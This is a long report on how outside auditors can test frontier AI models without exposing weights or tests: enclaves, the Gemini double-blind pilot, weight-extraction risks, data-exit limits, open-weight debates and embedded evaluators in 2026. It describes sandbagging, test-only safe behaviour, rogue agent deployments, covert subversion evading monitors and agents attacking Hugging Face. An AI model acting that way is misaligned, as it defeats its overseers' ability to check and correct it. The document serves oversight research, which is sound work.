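An auditor can write a test using a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but contains none of its learned weights. Once the test runs without errors, the developer runs it on the real model and returns the results. This works well for tests the auditor can fully specify in advance, such as applying a finished probe to 10,000 prompts.

This approach works badly for exploration. In Anthropic's hidden-objectives game, a researcher found the invented training documents by looking at active features and following up the interesting ones. If each of 30 such steps needed a day for approval, the search would take a month. A mock with the same number of layers and the same width as the real model would also reveal the real model's architecture. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that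 even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

A secure room would let evaluators explore a model faster. Apollo Research suggests that they could work with the weights in a SCIF, the kind of room governments use for classified material. Evaluators could use any tool on the room's computers and see the result immediately. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including vetting, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

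Evaluators who test a model on the developer's premises can remember what they saw, even if the developer searches them for storage devices. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Auditors also have little privacy when they work on-site. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site tests in principle but considered them unfeasible.

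### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can use one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. A test then goes roughly as follows:

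1. The developer and the auditor agree on the software that the enclave will run.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints. This is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, anyone can work out the expected fingerprints independently.
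4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results. It keeps everything in memory encrypted with a temporary key, and destroys the key when it shuts down.

Agreeing on the software is difficult if either side's code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two matrices, none of which can send data anywhere. The auditor doesn't learn how the developer's code works but can be fairly confident that it isn't copying the test.

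The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, if the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, or if the software has a security flaw. Software flaws are the most ordinary of these risks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of a system in which Meta uses enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to process private messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Some could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Attestation can prove which software is running, but someone still has to check it for flaws.

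### The Gemini pilot

The first trials used a public model and public data. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a few questions from a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), each party could approve or refuse every computation, and the run took under two hours once the model and data were in place.

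In the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested it on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

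Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the hardware lets both sides verify cryptographically that their secrets stay private. The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes a weaker guarantee. Google's engineers couldn't easily rewrite the model's code using only public functions, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because Google uses private keys to build it. Google's own services both signed and checked the attestation report.

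An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested. The arrangement probably prevents Google from accidentally adding the prompts to its training data, which was one of the main aims. It protects AVERI much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and went ahead with the pilot.

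The model ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would need at least 25 such chips just to hold the weights, and Trask and colleagues say running across many machines is the next step. Some developers would also have to move their models to different chips. Google's TPUs didn't yet support this kind of protection, according to elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

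Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. They consider the hardware cost a smaller obstacle than the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at once. Developers may eventually pay for much of this anyway, since enclaves also protect weights from theft. Irregular, a security company that published a paper on the subject with Anthropic, calls enclaves promising for protecting weights, particularly those of models with dangerous abilities.

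### The "glass-box" proposal

The Gemini pilot hid the test and the weights from the opposite side, but it didn't let the auditors look inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an arrangement that would. It calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation and combines three parts:

1. An enclave, or a group of them, runs the model and the test.
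2. A standard interface, called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, gives the auditor signals from inside the model without revealing the weights themselves.
3. A controlled exit checks and limits the data that leaves the enclave, so that the auditor can't piece the model together from the results.

The proposal is for questions that black-box tests can't answer reliably, such as whether a model is suppressing an ability or whether a developer really removed hazardous knowledge. It includes three ways of dividing trust among the parties, so that a developer who objects to one might accept another. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production use, but the interface as a design that still needs to be built and tested. The suggested first step is a small pilot facility.

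Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has published a closely related design and tested part of it. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, the design lets auditors record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handled each token. The design doesn't mention fine-tuning, which is a large omission for auditors looking for suppressed abilities. A little training worked best in AISI's sandbagging game and undid most of the unlearning that Che and colleagues tested. A later version could add fine-tuning, since enclaves don't prevent training inside them.

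Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips in an enclave, using a tool from the UK AI Security Institute to copy out activations. The enclave's encryption made the model run 33.4% slower with the tool, compared with 6.7% slower in ordinary use. A chip normally replays a stored sequence of hundreds of operations for each token. To copy out the activations, the tool has to turn off this replay and send the operations one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt all of that traffic.

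The tool caused most of the delay. In the fullest set of timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma give, a run without encryption took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tool, about three and a half times as long. Encryption in the enclave raised that to 2.168 seconds, an increase of a little over a third. They think a tool designed for enclaves could avoid some of the delay.

Under any of these designs, the developer still decides whether to take part and which operations to allow. Brundage and colleagues note that outside access generally depends on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and the ones that exist. A standard interface would at least make refusals easier to compare, because an auditor could report that one company allowed input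 gradients and another didn't.

### What a model's outputs give away

Even a list of logits reveals something about the model that produced it. In the last step of a language model, a fixed matrix of weights multiplies a final list of *d* activations to give one logit per token:

logits = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the list of *d* activations, and *W* has one row of *d* weights for each token in the vocabulary. *d* is the model's width, which developers often keep secret.

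Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and its rows of weights are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Activations (hidden) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4, 2 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is exactly 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Every further list will also be a mixture of the first two, because the model computes all four logits from only two numbers. The outsider can therefore conclude that the width is 2. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the first 4,096 lists would normally be independent, and the rest would be mixtures of them.

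The outsider can also use the same lists to work out *W* almost completely. They can't determine it exactly because doubling every weight in *W* and halving every activation would produce the same logits, as would many other matched changes to the weights and activations.

Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The APIs they attacked returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but customers could raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers reconstructed the full lists. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from the kind of ambiguity just described. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering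 its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The attack reached only the last layer, so it didn't produce a working copy of any model. It also doesn't mean that developers must withhold all log-probabilities from auditors. An auditor who wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular dangerous answer needs only one log-probability for each token of that answer, not all 100,000, and doesn't need to raise any scores.

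Activations can reveal much more. If an interface returned the numbers going into and coming out of a single matrix with *d* inputs, *d* independent pairs would be enough to solve for every weight in it. With a width of 10,000, those pairs would total about 400 megabytes. An interface can make this harder by returning activations only from points separated by more complicated steps.

### Limiting what leaves

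A limit on outgoing data makes stealing a whole model slow. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying them would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. An auditor with 20 working days could take at most 1% of the model.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A thief could store each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, which cuts the time to 500 days. Five people with separate limits could then finish in 100 days, so the limit has to apply to the combined total for everyone with access to the model. The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. The matrix in the last example would fit within a single day's limit, and the model's width would fit in a couple of bytes.

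The limit restricts honest auditors too, though how much depends on where they do their work. Suppose the model has 10,000 activations at each of 100 layers, stored at two bytes each:

| What the auditor takes out | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| A trained probe for one layer | 20 KB | 2 seconds |
| The probe's scores on a million replies | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| Input gradient for a 1,000-token prompt | 20 MB | 29 minutes |
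| Activations at one layer for a million tokens | 20 GB | 20 days |
| Activations at all layers for a million tokens | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| Gradient with respect to every weight, for one prompt | 2 TB | 2,000 days |

The limit on data leaving the enclave will severely hamper an auditor who collects activations to analyse elsewhere, but will hardly affect one who trains the probe inside and takes out only the scores. It will hardly affect fine-tuning either, because the gradients used for every weight can stay inside the enclave.

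If the developer limits what leaves the system strictly enough, it can be less strict about the programs that auditors run. A program could hide weights in the last digits of the probe's scores, but a million two-byte scores can carry at most 2 megabytes. Rounding the scores would reduce that further. Letting auditors run such programs is better for them than a fixed menu, because they can try methods invented after the developer built the interface.

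*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, lists seven security risks of outside access. An enclave that limits how much data can leave mainly protects against model theft. It protects less against capability reconstruction, which can mean training another model to imitate this one. Twenty gigabytes of plain text is about five billion tokens, which would be useful training data for a competitor, so a developer might want a much lower limit for text than for numbers. The enclave also offers little protection if an auditor finds and leaks a jailbreak, or if somebody steals the auditor's password.

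### Hiding the tests from the developer

Evaluators want some privacy too, because a developer who has seen a test can train the model to pass it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or to behave safely only on the tests. Test questions can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had benchmark questions in their training data. A developer can promise not to log an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator has no way to check.

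Hiding a test also means the developer can't point out mistakes in it. When METR reviewed gpt-oss, it could question a faulty biology benchmark because OpenAI had described its methods. A developer who gets only a bad score from a secret test can't tell whether the model or the test is at fault, and can't easily fix the model. The evaluator could reveal a random tenth of the questions afterwards and replace them, or ask another evaluator to review the questions.

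Secrecy could also help a dishonest evaluator. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The developer might notice the requests on an ordinary API, but wouldn't see them in an enclave that hides prompts and answers. The two sides could agree to release only scores to prevent this, but auditors often need to read the answers. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand.

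A simpler option is to give the model and the test to an organisation that both sides trust, which then runs the test on the model. *TRUCE* (2024) compares this option with enclaves. Using a trusted organisation requires no special hardware, but the developer has to let its weights leave the company, and anyone who broke into the organisation could get both the model and the test.

### Is it the real model?

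An auditor who never holds the weights needs some assurance that the tested model is the one the public uses. A developer could load a safer version into the test enclave, or load an older one by mistake. Attestation can show that the enclave loaded weights with a certain fingerprint, but it can't show that the developer uses the same weights to serve the public. To show that, the developer could also serve the public from enclaves and let anyone check that the fingerprints match.

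An easier check is to use Gao and colleagues' test to compare answers saved during the audit with answers from the public API after release. The enclave would supply the reference sample that outsiders can't normally get for a closed model.

Cryptography offers a stricter method that doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that weights with this fingerprint produced a certain answer, without revealing anything else about them. But according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, such proofs make a model several orders of magnitude slower. If a ten-second answer took a thousand times longer, a single machine would need more than three years to produce 10,000 answers.

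Checking a random sample takes much less work than proving everything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system in which devices on the developer's network record evidence of what its machines are running. The verifier receives only signed fingerprints of this evidence, which prevent the developer from changing it later. The verifier then picks some records at random, and the developer has to produce them for examination in a secure environment. By the rule of three, checking 300 records would give the verifier about a 95% chance of catching a developer that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers. The developer would have to allow monitoring equipment on the network that serves its customers.

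## Does the need for scrutiny justify releasing weights openly?

The need for scrutiny is a good reason to publish the weights of a model that can't do much harm. It is a much weaker reason to publish a dangerous model's weights, because vetted outsiders could run most of the same tests without a public copy, and nobody can take back weights once they are public. The best argument for publishing a dangerous model's weights is that under vetted access, the developer usually decides who can test the model and what they can say afterwards.

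### The argument for open release

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Good scrutiny of a model requires white-box access.
2. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access.
3. So publishing the weights makes AI safer.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers, makes a milder version of this case. It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

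Experiments so far show that outside testers need white-box access only for some questions. An auditor can measure average bias with queries, but usually has to fine-tune a model to find out whether unlearning removed its knowledge or hid it. Even those questions justify giving white-box access only to auditors, not to everyone. Casper and colleagues, who made the best-known case for white-box audits in 2024, proposed research APIs, secure rooms and duties of confidentiality, and compared on-site audits to nuclear inspections. They did not conclude that developers should publish their weights.

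The second premise is true of the published model, for anyone with the hardware to run it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the extra scrutiny does more good than the extra misuse does harm.

### What researchers gain from a public copy

Researchers with a public copy don't need anyone's permission to choose a question, invent a method or publish the result. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Several of the experiments described earlier also depended on published weights:

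| Study | What the researchers did | Why an ordinary API would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues (2025), on Llama 3 8B | Tried to restore unlearned knowledge by changing weights and activations | At most, it offers one fixed training method, with no control over activations |
| Feng and colleagues (2026), on QwQ-32B | Fixed the values of thousands of neurons while holding the push towards refusal constant | Customers can't read or set activations |
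| Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), on Llama 3.3 70B | Trained 56 versions with hidden behaviours and compared tools for finding them | Five of the tools read or changed activations |

A flexible research API could in principle have supported all three. NDIF offers something close to that, but only for models that are already public. With a closed model, each team would have had to persuade the developer first, and Sheshadri and colleagues would have needed it to host 56 deliberately flawed versions of its model.

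A public copy also lets other people repeat a test on the same model, even years later. Wang and colleagues, for example, could re-examine models from somebody else's project. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, lists fixed versions and reproducible attacks among the benefits of open weights. A developer that serves a closed model can retire it at any time, and then nobody outside the company can check the published results.

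Open release also lets more people scrutinize a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), says that it extends oversight to regulators, civil society and the companies that build on a model. The paper also says that misuse of the largest open models is mostly a risk from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But the same requirements keep out many academics. The State of AI, a news site, objects that community scrutiny works only if someone pays the people doing it. The letter's signatories ask for more computing power for researchers and public investment in evaluation tools, but they don't say who should pay for the work itself.

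### What the weights leave out

Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. In Anthropic's hidden-objectives game, the only team without the training data was the only team that failed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched public training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Access to the weights of a model trained on that data would have been a poor substitute for searching the data itself. Outsiders also can't learn from weights what a developer's own tests found or how its managers responded.

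A copy of the weights doesn't include the filters and monitoring in the developer's product. An open model may also be used in dozens of products run by companies the developer doesn't control. Some of these may not run the weights the developer released, as Gao and colleagues' tests of Llama services showed. Someone who audits the official weights may therefore learn less than expected about what customers are using.

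### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Much of the safety research on open models is useful mainly if it also applies to the closed models that more people use. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it took the best open model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better.

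Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, illustrates the gap. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The four-month estimate is fairly generous to open models. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the gap would be six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months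 for hacking, according to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

A gap of this size probably doesn't matter much for research on methods. If a lie detector fails on unfamiliar lies in several open models, a developer of closed models should be wary of relying on a similar one. The same applies to a training method found to hide knowledge without removing it.

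Drawing conclusions about a particular closed model from open ones is much harder. Epoch's index measures ability, but two equally able models can have different safeguards and flaws because their developers trained them differently. Zou and colleagues used open models to develop attacks that worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, possibly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, shared training mattered more than similar ability. Cen and Alur treat related open models only as a complement to querying the system under audit.

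Studies of open stand-ins also come too late to inform a closed model's release. If an open model takes four months to catch up and a study of it takes another six, the results describe a level of ability that closed models reached ten months earlier. Some problems may also appear first in the newest closed models. Nobody could have learned from an open model that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

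Comparisons between open and closed models can be unfair to the open ones. Researchers can observe much more of an open model, so they may report more flaws in it even if it doesn't have more. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends acknowledging this difference in access.

### Flaws that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Publishing weights can make flaws easier to find, but if evaluators had found one equally bad in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI couldn't have removed the copies already in use, even if it had published a better version.

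The letter's signatories compare open models to open-source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, makes a similar point in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. He says that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, but that this also lets people fix them.

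The comparison works for flaws that harm the person running the model, such as a backdoor, because that person has a reason to install the corrected version. Even then, Tse and colleagues note, nobody can make downstream developers adopt an update. The comparison doesn't work for flaws that help the person running the model harm others, because someone who wants help making a nerve agent, for example, will keep the old copy.

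Fine-tuning has the same problem, because the access that lets a researcher look for suppressed abilities lets anyone else use them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one study in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another in which about 100 examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Providing fine-tuning through an API doesn't remove this risk, since researchers have stripped a closed model's protections that way too. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, close the account and delete the altered model.

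How much this matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" threshold even after hostile fine-tuning. If that was right, publishing the weights added less danger than the missing safeguards might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite the report to say that the benefits may outweigh the risk but leave out the restriction to less capable models, although their framework is about models at or near the frontier.

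Most research on testing methods can use models that are safe enough to release openly. The studies by Che, Feng and Sheshadri all used models much less capable than those at the frontier. Researchers need a dangerous model mainly to study its dangerous abilities, and publishing its weights for that purpose would give everyone else access to those abilities too.

### Vetted access and its critics

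A developer could instead give vetted researchers white-box access through a research API, a secure room or an enclave. They could run nearly all the tests that open weights allow, and the developer could withdraw access from anyone who misused it. However, fewer researchers would have access, and they could repeat their tests only while the developer kept the model available.

Defenders of open release can reply that the developer would then choose who examines the model and what they publish. OpenAI, for example, required nondisclosure agreements for both METR's review of the gpt-oss tests and its own biology bounty. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access. A developer has the least reason to approve the researchers most likely to embarrass it, but it can't stop them from studying the model once it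 has published the weights.

That is a strong objection to letting developers control access, but publishing the weights is only one way to remove that control. A regulator or an independent body could choose the researchers and guarantee their right to publish, perhaps after a delay for the developer to fix flaws. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, this seems much better than publishing the weights. It would still exclude people whom the regulator or independent body had no reason to pick, such as a student with an unusual idea.

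Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is probably the best-known critic of the letter. He says he has never wanted a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is most worried about biology, where an attacker might act quickly but a defence might take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The results would show whether openness adds to the risk.

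Open models sometimes help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j told Cybernews. This supports the signatories' point about cybersecurity but doesn't address Amodei's point about biology.

Both sides have money at stake. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the closed companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that cheaper open models also threaten their business. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open model GLM-5.3, helped produce Tse and colleagues' framework. Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk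 in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

The same article quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Vetted access does little to prevent that, so someone who rejects the argument from scrutiny could still reasonably favour open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a lot of power.

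Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with partial access before the weights become public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Since a developer can't take weights back once they are public, it makes sense to start with vetted access whenever the danger is uncertain. But a developer that prefers to keep its model closed can start with vetted access and never go further.

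## What access do outside evaluators have in 2026?

In 2026, several outside evaluators began working embedded in AI companies, where they can query unreleased models, read training records and talk to staff. They see far more than a customer, but most of what they have gained is outside-the-box access. The published terms contain little about activations or fine-tuning, and they usually allow the company to remove confidential evidence from the final report.

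### Internal models at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR's summary doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, and doesn't give staff numbers.

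METR concluded that these agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. Testing a model helps show whether it has the skill to do this and, less reliably, whether it would try. Whether it would succeed depends on the company's security and monitoring, which METR could learn about only from the company.

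The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also let any company leave silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew.

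METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part.

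### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters gives no end date for the arrangement.

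Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

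SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

The ban on seeing the architecture could be a serious obstacle to white-box tests, because activations from every layer would reveal the model's depth and width. Anthropic could avoid this by returning only finished results, but Reuters doesn't say whether it does. The reported terms don't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. METR may be able to use the same white-box tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, or the ban may prevent it from doing so.

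METR was already working at Anthropic on a separate project to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A small team did the work over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, computing and staffing data, and test results for released and unreleased models. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

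METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. For its estimate, METR needed a series of results over time, which no test of a single model could provide, however deep the access. It also needed computing records to check whether faster growth in computing explained the change.

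METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it was and wasn't able to discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

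That is a reasonable defence, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be useful to competitors. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence. That judgment is still useful because METR was free to disagree with its host. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

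Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess.

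### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ a lot:

| Evaluator | People and time | Task | Main material | Access to model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Code, training data, training transcripts and rewards, monitoring records | Queries to checkpoints; activations and fine-tuning unclear |
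| Goodfire | Unclear | Monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Analysis of internals; fine-tuning unclear |
| METR | Unclear | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts, test results, monitoring records | Samples from checkpoints; activations and fine-tuning unclear |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; team size unclear | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, tests, transcripts, safety documents | Activations and fine-tuning not mentioned |

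A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it doesn't seem to have access to the weights themselves. METR's terms similarly refer to sampling, which means getting answers from each version. Querying checkpoints lets evaluators see when a behaviour appeared during training, but they could do it through an ordinary black-box interface.

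Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, so it almost certainly has some access to activations. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but it seems to have the weakest claim of the four to be auditing the models, even though its access to them seems to be the deepest.

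Apollo can see information relevant to agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest people. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that Apollo works on OpenAI's equipment and must keep a record of formal conversations.

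Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

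This rule could weaken the interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can check the monitoring records and report any gap it finds. If the terms don't cover those records, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Transluce describes its terms of access most clearly, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its team will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of its own tests and tools. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

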